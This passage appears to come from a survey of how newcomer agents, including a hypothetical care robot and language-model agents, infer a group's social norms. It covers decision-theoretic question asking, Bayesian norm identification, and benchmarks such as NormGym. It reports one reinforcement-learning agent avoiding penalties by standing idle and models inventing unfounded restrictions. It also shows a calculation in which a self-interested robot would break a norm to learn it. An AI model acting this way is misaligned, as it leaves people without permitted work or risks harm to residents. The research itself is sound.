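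*Value of Information* (2026), a framework for deciding when AI agents should ask people questions, uses a standard idea from decision theory. The value of a question q is the expected utility of choosing after the answer, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

VoI(q) = E<sub>y</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | b<sub>y</sub>)] − max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | b)

Here b is what the agent currently believes, b<sub>y</sub> is what it would believe after answer y, and EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b. For each question, the agent subtracts the utility lost by asking from the question's value. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it stops asking and acts.

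In a constructed example, the care robot has a plan worth 12 points that it knows is permitted. Another plan, whose status is unknown, is worth 20 points, but there is a 60 per cent chance that it is prohibited and would bring a sanction of 15 points. The expected value of the unknown plan is 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11 points, so without further information the robot should choose the permitted one.

Now suppose a nurse can tell the robot for certain whether the unknown plan is prohibited. There is a 60 per cent chance she will say it is, and the robot will take the safe plan for 12 points. Otherwise it will take the unknown plan for 20. Its expected utility rises to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.2, so the answer is worth 3.2 points. The robot should ask her as long as it loses fewer than 3.2 points by doing so.

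The value of asking depends on how likely the prohibition is:

| Chance of prohibition | Unknown plan | Best choice without asking | With a certain answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.25 | 19.25 | 19.6 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 15.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 11 | 12 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 12 | 12.8 | 0.8 |

If the robot loses 1 point for asking a question, it should ask when the chance that the unknown plan is prohibited is between about 14 and 87.5 per cent. Below that range it should take the unknown plan without asking, and above it the safe plan. These limits depend on the values of the plans and the size of the sanction, so the same limits won't be right in every situation.

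An unreliable answer is worth less. If the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, she has a 44 per cent chance of saying that the plan is permitted. If she does, the robot should still think it about 27 per cent likely that the plan is prohibited, which makes the plan worth about 15.9 points. The robot's expected score if it asks is therefore 0.44 × 15.9 + 0.56 × 12, or about 13.7, so her answer is worth 1.7 points instead of 3.2. If she is right only 55 per cent of the time, her answer is worth nothing, because the robot should take the safe plan whatever she says.

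A dishonest answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose the informant says that the unknown plan is permitted whether or not it is. A robot that expects this learns nothing and takes the safe plan for 12 points, while one that believes the informant takes the unknown plan, which is worth only 11 on average. The robot should consider who is answering before it decides whether to ask.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that take the initiative, notes that an answer can also change what the agent is authorised to do. The framework records authorisations separately from the agent's beliefs, and updates that record only when an answer includes a verified permission. In the care home, a resident can only tell the robot whether it may cross the room, but the nurse in charge may be able to give it permission. Asking her may therefore be worthwhile even if the robot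 is already sure that crossing is normally prohibited. An answer has no positive value if it would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions.

Waiting is like asking a question that may go unanswered, and it takes time. Suppose the robot in the example has an even chance of learning for certain whether crossing is prohibited if it watches the room for ten minutes, and otherwise learns nothing. Certain knowledge is worth 3.2 points, so watching is worth 1.6. If the delay loses 1 point, watching gains 0.6, while asking a reliable nurse gains 2.2 if that also subtracts 1 point. The robot should ask the nurse if she is there. Otherwise it should watch, unless the delay would lose more than 1.6 points, in which case it should take the safe plan immediately.

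If the robot had no safe plan and its only other option were to do nothing, for 0 points, it would do better to risk the unknown plan, for an expected 11. This is another reason for a newcomer to learn some permissions early, since they give it an acceptable alternative while it finds out about the rest.

Over a longer period, the robot might also find out by trying the unknown plan. Suppose it faces the same choice on ten days and the staff sanction every violation. If it always takes the safe plan, it earns 120 points. If it tries the unknown plan on the first day, it can expect 11 points that day and 15.2 on each of the other nine, a total of 147.8. If it instead asks on the first day and gets a reliable answer, it can expect 152 points, minus any points it loses by asking. So if asking loses it more than 4.2 points, a purely self-interested robot will risk breaking the norm to learn it.

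This calculation counts only the robot's gains and losses, and leaves out any harm to the residents, such as somebody tripping over the robot or losing a place in the queue. Including that harm can change the value of asking. Suppose the chance of prohibition is 30 per cent, and a violation would do 10 points of harm to the residents on top of the robot's sanction of 15. The unknown plan is then worth 20 − 0.3 × 25 = 12.5 points. It is still slightly better than the safe plan, but the value of asking rises from 2.1 points to 5.1, so a robot that ignored the harm would ask too rarely. Whether the robot may knowingly break a norm when the total gains outweigh the total losses is a separate moral question.

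*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for language model agents that depends on their assumptions rather than on weighing pros and cons. An agent may take an action only if it deals with every assumption behind the action in one of three ways: it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled it after the agent raised it, or the agent tells the user about it while the user can still undo the action. For example, an agent that has to cancel a reservation and finds two that match can ask which one the user means. It can also cancel one and then mention the other while the cancellation can still be reversed.

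The standard concerns what a user wants rather than what a society prohibits, but an agent could also apply it to norms. The care robot could look for a notice about the common room, ask a nurse, or do something reversible and report it. For instance, it could place an order that the home can still cancel and tell the staff that it was unsure about its spending limit. Crossing the queue would not count as reversible, because the residents would already have had to make way by the time the robot reported it.

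## How much of a norm can be inferred from behaviour

When the care robot considered asking a nurse, it started from a 60 per cent chance that crossing the common room was prohibited. Newcomers who must find out the norms for themselves have to estimate such probabilities mainly by watching the society's members. The newcomers in Savarimuthu's and Alrawagfeh's work look for sanctions, which are rare where people behave well. Other researchers treat a norm as a hidden cause of ordinary behaviour. If people in a hurry keep walking the long way round a room, something is probably stopping them from crossing it, which may be a norm.

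### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Oren and Meneguzzi designed a newcomer that learns from agents who obey the norms. It knows the members' plan library, which contains every way a member could reach a goal. In this hierarchical library, a task such as travelling to Paris breaks down into subtasks, such as buying a ticket and getting to the airport, and these break down further until only basic actions remain. From a sequence of actions, the newcomer works out which task a member is carrying out, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence from its words.

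The newcomer then lists the other plans that start from the same situation and reach the same goal. After each journey it observes, it updates its list of possible norms:

- Whatever the member did is not prohibited, and may be obligatory.
- Whatever the member could have done on another plan, but did not do, may be prohibited, unless the newcomer has seen somebody do it.
- Whatever the member left out is not obligatory for that task.

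Suppose a newcomer watches drivers go from a depot to a hospital, and they can pass the school, go through the market or cross the bridge. The first driver goes through the market, so the newcomer concludes that the market road is allowed and perhaps obligatory, and that the other two roads may be prohibited. The next driver crosses the bridge, so the newcomer concludes that the bridge is not prohibited and the market road is not obligatory. Only the road past the school may still be prohibited. The newcomer permanently rules out that prohibition once anyone uses the road, even if that driver is violating a norm.

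Oren and Meneguzzi propose a second version to cope with violations. For each possible prohibition, it divides the number of times members avoided the action by the number of times they performed it, and keeps the prohibition if the ratio is above a threshold. If 46 drivers avoid the school road and 4 use it, the ratio is 11.5, so it keeps the ban at any threshold below that. This version also keeps a possible prohibition on anything nobody has yet done, even if nobody has had a reason to do it, so it starts out close to Prohibitive Closure.

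The method requires the newcomer to have the right plan library, recognise each plan correctly, and already know what the members find attractive apart from the norms. Oren and Meneguzzi think this is reasonable for a road network, where everyone may know the routes and the potholes but not where the police enforce the speed limit. They also assume that agents do not get in one another's way. Otherwise, a driver who avoids the school road because of a traffic jam would look like one obeying a ban.

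There is little evidence that the method works. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network, with norms about places to avoid or pass through and a ban on certain turns. When every driver complied, the newcomer identified the prohibitions and obligations, but when it had observed only a few journeys, it also inferred many false obligations. Some false obligations would remain however many journeys it observed. If all three routes leave the depot by the same gate, every driver uses that gate, and the newcomer cannot tell that they had no choice.

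### Updating the odds of a norm

The school road stays on the newcomer's list whether two drivers or two hundred have avoided it. Bayesian methods, by contrast, measure how strong the evidence is. They start with a prior, which is how likely a norm seems before the newcomer has watched anyone. They then use the likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the norm held. Combining the two gives the posterior, which is how likely the norm seems after the observation. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next observation.

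Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all:

new odds = old odds × p(observation | norm) / p(observation | no norm)

They use odds because several norms can hold at once, so the probabilities of the candidates need not add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihoods, the learner needs a model of how members choose. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a member first decides whether to comply. If it decides to comply, it picks at random from the plans that break no norm. Otherwise, it picks at random from all the plans. In the road example, suppose the norm bans the school road and members decide to comply 99 per cent of the time. The probability that a driver goes through the market is 1/3 without the ban and 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.498, with it. Seeing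 a driver go through the market therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by about 1.5.

Cranefield and colleagues start each norm at odds of 0.5, or 1 to 2. One trip through the market raises the odds of the ban to 0.75, and a second trip that avoids the school raises them to 1.1. After ten such trips, the odds are about 28 to 1.

The model also covers sanctions. In the experiments, members notice 99 per cent of violations and sanction 99 per cent of those they notice, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. If an eleventh driver passes the school and nobody objects, the odds fall from 28 to 1 in favour of the ban to about 180 to 1 against. If somebody objects, the odds hardly change, because two effects almost cancel out. The sanction is strong evidence for the ban, but the violation is evidence against it, since members of this society rarely break norms.

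Sanctions are much more informative where violations are common. If members ignore the norms 30 per cent of the time, a single sanctioned trip past the school raises the odds from 0.5 to about 15. Unlike Alrawagfeh's newcomer, the learner can also allow for lax enforcement, giving a lack of punishment little weight if it knows that members punish only one violation in twenty. But it has to know the rates of compliance and enforcement, and a newcomer often does not.

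### When avoiding something is good evidence

The three roads in the example were equally attractive. Let s be the share of drivers who would take the school road if there were no norm, and c the rate of compliance. Under the same model, each trip that avoids the school multiplies the odds of a ban by

c / (1 − s) + (1 − c).

The table shows how much depends on s when c is 99 per cent and the odds start at 0.5.

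| Share who would use the school road without a norm | Factor per trip | Odds after 3 trips | Odds after 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 28 |
| 80% | 4.96 | 61 | 4.5 million |

A learner can suspect a norm after only a few observations if people are avoiding something tempting. It learns almost nothing from seeing them avoid something that hardly anyone wants to do, and if nobody wants to do it, watching longer does not help. The learner also has to be right about what tempts people. If it thinks the school road is the fastest, but drivers avoid that road because everyone knows it is full of potholes, the learner will soon be confident of a ban that does not exist.

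### Experiments on graphs and blocks

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph of 35 nodes, where agents travelled from one node to another under seven norms. The norms required or prohibited visiting certain nodes, in some cases only after a particular other node. The learner adopted the highest-ranked of 1,932 candidate norms, usually 18 of them, even if some probably did not exist.

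Precision and recall here measure the learner's behaviour rather than the accuracy of its list of norms. Precision is the share of the learner's own plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all truly compliant plans that the learner allows itself. The table gives both as percentages after 20 observations with sanctions visible.

| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
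|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65 | 96 | 67 | 85 |
| Mining sanctions | 45 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian learner did far better than the methods it was compared with, but about a third of its plans still broke a real norm. That rate would be too high for a care robot.

The rival methods failed because they inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly every plan. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the real norms were of the kinds their own method can express. They also gave the plan-recognition method a threshold of 0.5, which is low. In a town with three equally popular roads and no norms, drivers avoid each road twice as often as they use it, so all three would pass the test for a prohibition.

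A learner that chooses from a list of candidate norms cannot find one that is not on the list. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replace the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. The learner starts from a random norm, changes part of it, and tends to keep the change if the new version explains the behaviour better. The prior gives higher probability to short, general norms, and a probability of one half to there being no norm.

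In one experiment, a learner tried to infer a norm from the behaviour of a simulated robot arm that moved blocks between three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, the arm had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. When the arm ignored this norm in at most a quarter of its runs, the learner's best explanation was the real norm or one equivalent to it for that task. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes explained the behaviour better than the real norm did. Even then, at least 77 per cent of what the learner did complied with the real norm.

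Cranefield and Dhiman's results also call for some caution, because the experiments used a single real norm, ran three trials at each violation rate, and assumed that the learner knew that rate. The searches also did not settle into a stable distribution. The learner could still find a good candidate, but it could not reliably estimate a norm's probability from how often the norm came up in the search. The robot would need that probability to decide whether to ask a nurse.

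### Learning from three experienced agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used a simulated world with orchards, a river and marked territories instead of graphs. Agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so some agent has to clean it. A learner joined three experienced agents, including a cleaner and a farmer, for a 300-step episode. The experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. One obligation required a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner had 68 candidate norms.

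For each candidate norm, the learner works out how valuable each available action would be to another agent if the norm held, and expects the agent to favour the more valuable actions. Suppose an agent passes apples on another agent's territory without taking them. A self-interested agent would probably have taken them, so a norm against taking apples there becomes more likely. Because the learner assumes that agents share norms, it can combine its observations of all three agents.

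By the end of the episode, the learner had identified an average of 83 per cent of the five real norms, counting a norm as identified when the learner was at least 95 per cent sure of it. But only 32 per cent of the norms it was this sure of were real. These averages suggest that it believed in about thirteen norms, of which four were real. More time did not make its beliefs more accurate. A quarter of the way through the episode, 47 per cent of them were correct, though it had found only 25 per cent of the real norms.

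Some of the false norms came from features of the environment. The learner concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, but the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty most of the time, so agents rarely had a chance to move under those conditions. Other false norms were near-duplicates of one another. A river that is more than 40 per cent dirty is also more than 30 per cent dirty, so the same behaviour supported norms with either figure. The learner updated its belief in each norm as if it were the only one. This made the calculation manageable, but finding a norm that explained the behaviour well did not make the learner doubt the redundant ones.

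The learner also missed a norm that did exist. The farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps the learner was on average only 40 per cent confident that this obligation existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the learner mistook a norm that was hard to fulfil for one that did not exist.

Suppose that nurses must answer a call bell within a minute but are so busy that they do so only 40 per cent of the time. A learner expects them to answer in time on 90 per cent of calls if there is an obligation, and on 5 per cent if there is not. If it watches ten calls and sees four answered in time, the odds shift by a factor of 7 against an obligation, because the six failures count heavily against one. If the learner knew that busy nurses with this obligation succeed only 40 per cent of the time, the same ten calls would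 shift the odds by a factor of 260 in favour of an obligation.

Obligations were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, six agents lived for a limited time, and a novice replaced each one that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations sometimes disappeared when agents lived for 600. Everyone in the group demonstrated the prohibition, but the obligations applied to particular roles, so a novice cleaner could learn from only one other cleaner. The agents also kept changing which suspected norms they followed, and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. A care robot may have no one in its role to learn from, since it may be the only robot in the home.

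### What silly rules tell a newcomer

A newcomer that has identified a rule may still not know whether the group enforces its rules. Important rules are often poor evidence of this, because people seldom break them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argue that "silly" rules, which have no direct benefit, can help by showing newcomers whether a group enforces its norms. Köster and colleagues' agents gained a different benefit from a silly rule, which was practice in punishing.

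Suppose the care home has a rule against putting cups on the piano, which nobody plays. Somebody breaks it almost every day, whereas residents hit one another perhaps twice a year. The robot thinks the staff are either strict, correcting 90 per cent of violations, or lax, correcting 10 per cent. Each time it sees a nurse tell somebody to move a cup, the odds that the staff are strict rise by a factor of 9. Two corrections raise the odds by a factor of 81, probably long before the robot sees how the staff react to a fight.

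The inference from trivial rules to serious ones depends on groups enforcing both to a similar degree, and some groups do not. Nurses may correct people about cups because it is easy, but avoid confronting a violent resident. Trivial rules can also mislead a newcomer about what the group cares about.

Inference can also create silly rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners tried following norms they suspected existed, saw one another complying, and became more confident in those norms. They eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. So in a group with many newcomers, a mistaken inference can become true, because a rule that everyone believes in and follows is a norm of the group.

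### Whether observation can settle the question

The experiments measure how well particular learners do. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a newcomer could ever be certain which normative system is in force from what it can see. The newcomer knows that the system is one of a given set, but it observes only part of what happens. A normative system can also change state, so an action that is forbidden now may be allowed on the next turn.

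In one example, a supplier serves its customers either in a fixed rotation or in the order in which they ask. If every customer places a new order as soon as its last one is filled, the two rules produce the same sequence, and a new customer cannot tell which is in force however long it watches. It can find out by cancelling an order and placing it again, if that is allowed. Under the rotation, the supplier still serves the new customer straight after the same customer as before. If the supplier goes by order of request, the new customer loses its place, and the supplier serves others between the two.

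Huang and colleagues study two decision problems, each of which has a yes or no answer for a given society and newcomer:

- **However it moves:** is there some length of time after which the newcomer will have recognised the norms, whatever it and the others do?
- **If it moves well:** is there at least one possible course of events in which the newcomer recognises the norms?

If the newcomer in the supplier example can cancel, the answer to the question about moving well is yes, but the answer to the other question is no, because the newcomer might never cancel. If the supplier's rotation skips every other customer, the answer to both is yes. A society can therefore make its norms easier to recognise by choosing different ones, without telling newcomers anything. Where it cannot choose different norms, more depends on how cleverly the newcomer explores.

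An algorithm can answer the "however it moves" question in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The "if it moves well" question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

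The stronger guarantee is easier to check because an algorithm can refute it by finding just two endless courses of events, under different norms, that look the same to the newcomer. It can search for them by running two normative systems side by side. Showing that a particular course of events reveals the norms is harder, because the algorithm has to rule out every other course that would look the same. This requires tracking the set of situations the newcomer might be in, and n situations can form 2<sup>n</sup> different sets.

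These results apply when a designer has a full model of the society and wants to know in advance whether newcomers can recognise its norms. They do not cover how long recognition takes, which may be very long even for a newcomer that is certain to succeed. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, so the question may be easy to answer for most real societies. Even a polynomial algorithm can be impractical, because its running time depends on the number of states, and a care home described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

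The model also makes certainty easier to reach than it would be in practice. Nobody in it breaks a norm, so the newcomer can rule out a candidate normative system after seeing one act that the system forbids. Where people sometimes break norms, the same act might be a violation, and the newcomer can only become more or less confident about which system is in force. The model also guarantees that the real norms are among the newcomer's candidates.

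### What behaviour leaves open

The same behaviour can fit several norms. Cranefield and colleagues describe a journey with a choice of two roads, where a ban on one has the same effect as an obligation to take the other. Cranefield and Dhiman give the example of a ban on putting green squares in a zone, which a learner cannot distinguish from a ban on all green blocks if the only green block is square. A learner that infers the wrong norm will still behave correctly until the situation changes. If a third road opens, a driver who believes in the ban will feel free to use it, but one who believes in the obligation will not.

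Behaviour may have causes other than norms. All the residents of a home may drink tea at four o'clock because they like it, because there is nothing else, or because they are expected to. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) treats norms and desires as rival causes of what people do. To tell them apart, an observer needs cases in which they conflict. If a resident who drinks coffee at every other time of day takes tea at four, a norm becomes more plausible, though the coffee may have run out.

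A resident who goes round the queue may be following a personal principle that nobody else shares. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews 15 years of work on norm identification and finds that distinguishing personal from societal norms is still an open problem when the observer can watch only one agent. Watching several agents helps, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner avoids the problem only by assuming that all norms are shared.

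Plan recognition and Bayesian methods were meant to find prohibitions that people rarely break, and they do so when the learner knows what people would otherwise have done. The learner usually knows this in simulations, because the researchers generated the behaviour with much the same model that the learner uses to interpret it. Real human behaviour does not come from that model, and few studies have tested the methods on it. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, look for norms in records of real political events and remark that comparatively little work has applied these methods to human society.

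The care robot may also want to do things that the people it watches do not. For example, it may want to recharge at a socket in a resident's bedroom at three in the morning. No member of staff has ever wanted to do that, so s is zero, and watching them for any length of time would not change the odds of a prohibition. The robot has to ask about norms of this kind or be told about them.

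## Whether present AI systems learn the norms of a group they join

The learners in the last section needed a list of candidate norms, or a grammar for generating them, and a model of how members choose their actions. A language model can work without these because it can put a guess about a norm into words and revise it. Developers now build many agents on language models, and researchers have tested whether these agents have normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's own conduct.

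### The NormGym test

The most direct test so far is NormGym. Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a group of 6 to 10 agents in a simulated café, drawn as a grid. Scripts control all the other agents. Every agent has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. A hidden norm applies to all of them, and when an agent breaks it, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside that agent for one step. One scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations.

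Li and colleagues made the 50 norms arbitrary so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about cafés. The norms belong to four families:

- Access norms (12) govern where an agent may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to be a zigzag.
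- Allocation norms (11) govern who may use a shared resource. For example, agents in orange shirts may sit only at the top left.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and records its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief, from 0 to 1. Its last belief then stays fixed for six tests, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must complete both parts of its errand without breaking the norm, so standing still counts as a failure.

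The table gives the percentage of tests in which each newcomer succeeded.

| Newcomer | Café | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Four small open models | 0 to 3.3 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Two reinforcement-learning designs | 8.0 and 12.7 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 |

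The strongest models failed mainly because they did not know the norm. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, but completed the errand without breaking a norm in only 55.3 per cent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm. A one-sentence description helped it more than spending 200 steps in the group did, which supports the view that a society should tell newcomers whatever it can put into words.

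The human figure reflects only the best performance on each of the 25 norms. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms, so about four people attempted each one. If everyone had a 41 per cent chance of solving a norm, at least one of four people would solve it 88 per cent of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of the tests, but a typical person may do no better than Claude Opus 5.

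No model was best at everything. In the café, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.7 per cent of the queue tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20.8 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, with 48.5 per cent against 30.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every test of a procedure norm. A care home that has seen a robot learn to queue therefore cannot assume that it will also learn which seats it must leave free.

The reinforcement-learning agents failed differently. Without penalties, one of the two designs reached all its goals in the café but broke the norm in most tests. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached 10.7 per cent of its goals, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited. It had learned to avoid penalties by not acting, much as Prohibitive Closure can stop an agent from doing anything useful.

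### What the models learned from

Li and colleagues also tracked how the written beliefs changed during the 200 steps by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate each one from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. When 30 people checked 300 of these ratings, they agreed with about 70 per cent and disagreed with 14 per cent. By this measure, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

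A model's belief improved most after the model itself received a sanction, and less after another agent did. It barely changed after other agents complied. The human participants reported learning mainly from watching others, or equally from watching and from their own violations.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Over those steps, the other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. NormGym sanctions every violation, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The model revised the belief only when one of its own moves was sanctioned. Alrawagfeh's newcomer, which learns permissions from unpunished actions, would have had ample evidence that these moves were allowed.

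Part of the difference may come from how NormGym presents the evidence. It gives a model a text record of the last ten steps, including any sanctions the model received, and up to five of the model's older violations. For each of those ten steps, the record includes the other agents' positions but not whether they had broken the norm. Their sanctions appear only as red crosses in the picture of the current step. The model keeps no trace of a cross after that step unless it mentions the cross in its written reasoning, which stays in the record for ten steps.

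The models therefore had better records of their own mistakes than of other agents' mistakes. To test how much this matters, researchers could record every agent's sanctions in the text and run the same tests again. Until they do, it is unclear whether the models cannot learn from others or mostly lacked a usable record. The designers of a care robot could avoid the problem by having it log the corrections that residents and staff receive as well as its own.

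The final beliefs also included many norms that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent were unfounded additions and another 29 per cent restated the task. In one case, the model described the queue correctly but added a required way out and several areas to avoid. It still had the highest success rate, probably because following an unnecessary restriction often leads only to a detour, whereas missing the real norm means failing the test.

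### Training a model to find norms

Training might improve normative competence. Li and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on examples of the task. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 from the same families for testing. One version of the model practised picking the norm from a list. Others practised choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or both.

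The model became much better at these exercises. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves, for instance, rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But in the full test its success rate rose from 0 to only 13.7 per cent after it practised both choosing and judging, and to at most 3.9 per cent after any single exercise. With 17 norms and three tests each, 13.7 per cent is 7 successes out of 51, so the differences between exercises amount to only a few tests.

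After training, the model still hardly changed its beliefs when it observed other agents. It had learned to judge a move when asked, but not to do so unprompted. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

### Telling norms from habits

An agent can also fail by learning too much from others. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a debating group. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent. The newcomer answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by reading two other agents' reasoning. Those agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response.", which doesn't indicate what was wrong.

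Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed any of the 48 norms, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. They then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that analyzes earlier messages and rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group. This helped considerably, though the results varied with the kind of norm and the model used for the module.

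One version of the module edits the draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a norm. This copying often worked when the norm was the only unusual thing about those messages, as expected on the view that agents can conform to norms without representing them.

It worked less well when the other agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as writing entirely in lower case. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits. One module's description of the norm included the required symbol, but also another symbol and two words that were only habits. The newcomer could have told the norm from the habits by comparing the other agents' messages, because everyone in the group followed the norm, while the habits belonged to individual agents.

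Wynn and colleagues then put the newcomer at a disadvantage if it copied the other agents. They limited its answers to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying, ran short of words, and did worse on both the questions and the norm. The strongest model used for the modules lost more than half of its performance on each.

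Irrelevant habits can mislead a newcomer, but GPT-5.6 Sol coped better with them in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had succeeded in every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it apparently took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way. All eight norms were easy for the model, and it could see another agent receive sanctions, which never happened in the debating group.

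### Being able to find norms and looking for them

NormGym's instructions tell the newcomer that a social norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, and that its goal during the 200 steps is to infer the norm. They also require it to state a belief about the norm at every step, so even an agent that would never have wondered whether the café had norms has to guess at them.

NormGym thus measures whether a model can find a norm, not whether it would look for one unasked. It also doesn't test whether a newcomer can recognise a sanction that nobody has explained, such as a nurse's frown, because the instructions say what a red cross means. Recognising such sanctions is part of normative competence.

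An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose the care robot's only instruction is to deliver snacks. It might correctly describe the queue if somebody asked what rule the residents were following, but otherwise never consider the question and cut through. Another robot might watch the room carefully for an hour and still draw the wrong conclusion. An extra line in its instructions may be enough to fix the first robot, but the second needs better inference or somebody to tell it the norm.

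The newcomer that had only a record of past debates provides some indirect evidence about whether a model looks for a group's norms. The record gave it examples of the norm, and it had a reason to use them, since the other agents' reasoning would improve its answers. It did much better once Wynn and colleagues added a separate step solely to fit its messages to the group, which suggests that a model may not use the evidence it has until its designers direct it to. But the newcomer's instructions did encourage it to take part in the group, and the added modules changed both how it processed the evidence and whether it paid attention to it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looking.

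A direct test would give the newcomer its errand without mentioning norms. Researchers would post the rules somewhere in the room and let the newcomer use a few steps to ask other agents questions. They would then record whether it read the rules, watched other agents or asked them before taking a route that might be forbidden. A second group of newcomers would get the same room and errand, with an added instruction to find out the norms. The difference in violations between the two groups would show how many happen because agents do not look for the norms.

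NormGym makes other simplifications. The newcomer cannot ask questions, though asking may be its best source of information, and a model that could ask might score higher. Every violation brings an immediate, public sanction, whereas a nurse might say nothing at the time and complain to the manager a week later. A model that faced rare or private sanctions would probably score lower. The group also has only one norm, which never changes. Developers have released newer models than those tested.

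Whether a norm is worth looking for depends partly on how the newcomer expects people to react to a violation, and models seem to predict these reactions inaccurately. According to Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026), a Hungarian press report, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the World Bank asked people and six language models the same questions about 450 norm violations. All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation, gossip or avoidance more often than people did. The difference was especially clear where people expected bystanders to do nothing.

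A newcomer with this bias would overestimate the risk of an action that might be prohibited. It might ask more questions than necessary, or keep to safe plans and never discover that the group is more tolerant than it thought, like the overcautious agents in Meneguzzi and colleagues' study. The bias could also make it less careful, because if it expects people to object to every violation, it may treat their silence as proof that an action is allowed. But the study of this bias compared predictions and did not test how the models behave in a group.

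### Giving the norms to a separate adviser

Designers who doubt that a model will find and respect norms can give that work to another part of the system. Alcaraz proposes such a design, named after Pinocchio, whose conscience is a cricket. A reinforcement-learning agent pursues its task, and a set of advisers serves as its conscience. The advisers represent the people with a stake in the agent's behaviour and exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the present situation. Their conclusion feeds into the agent's training.

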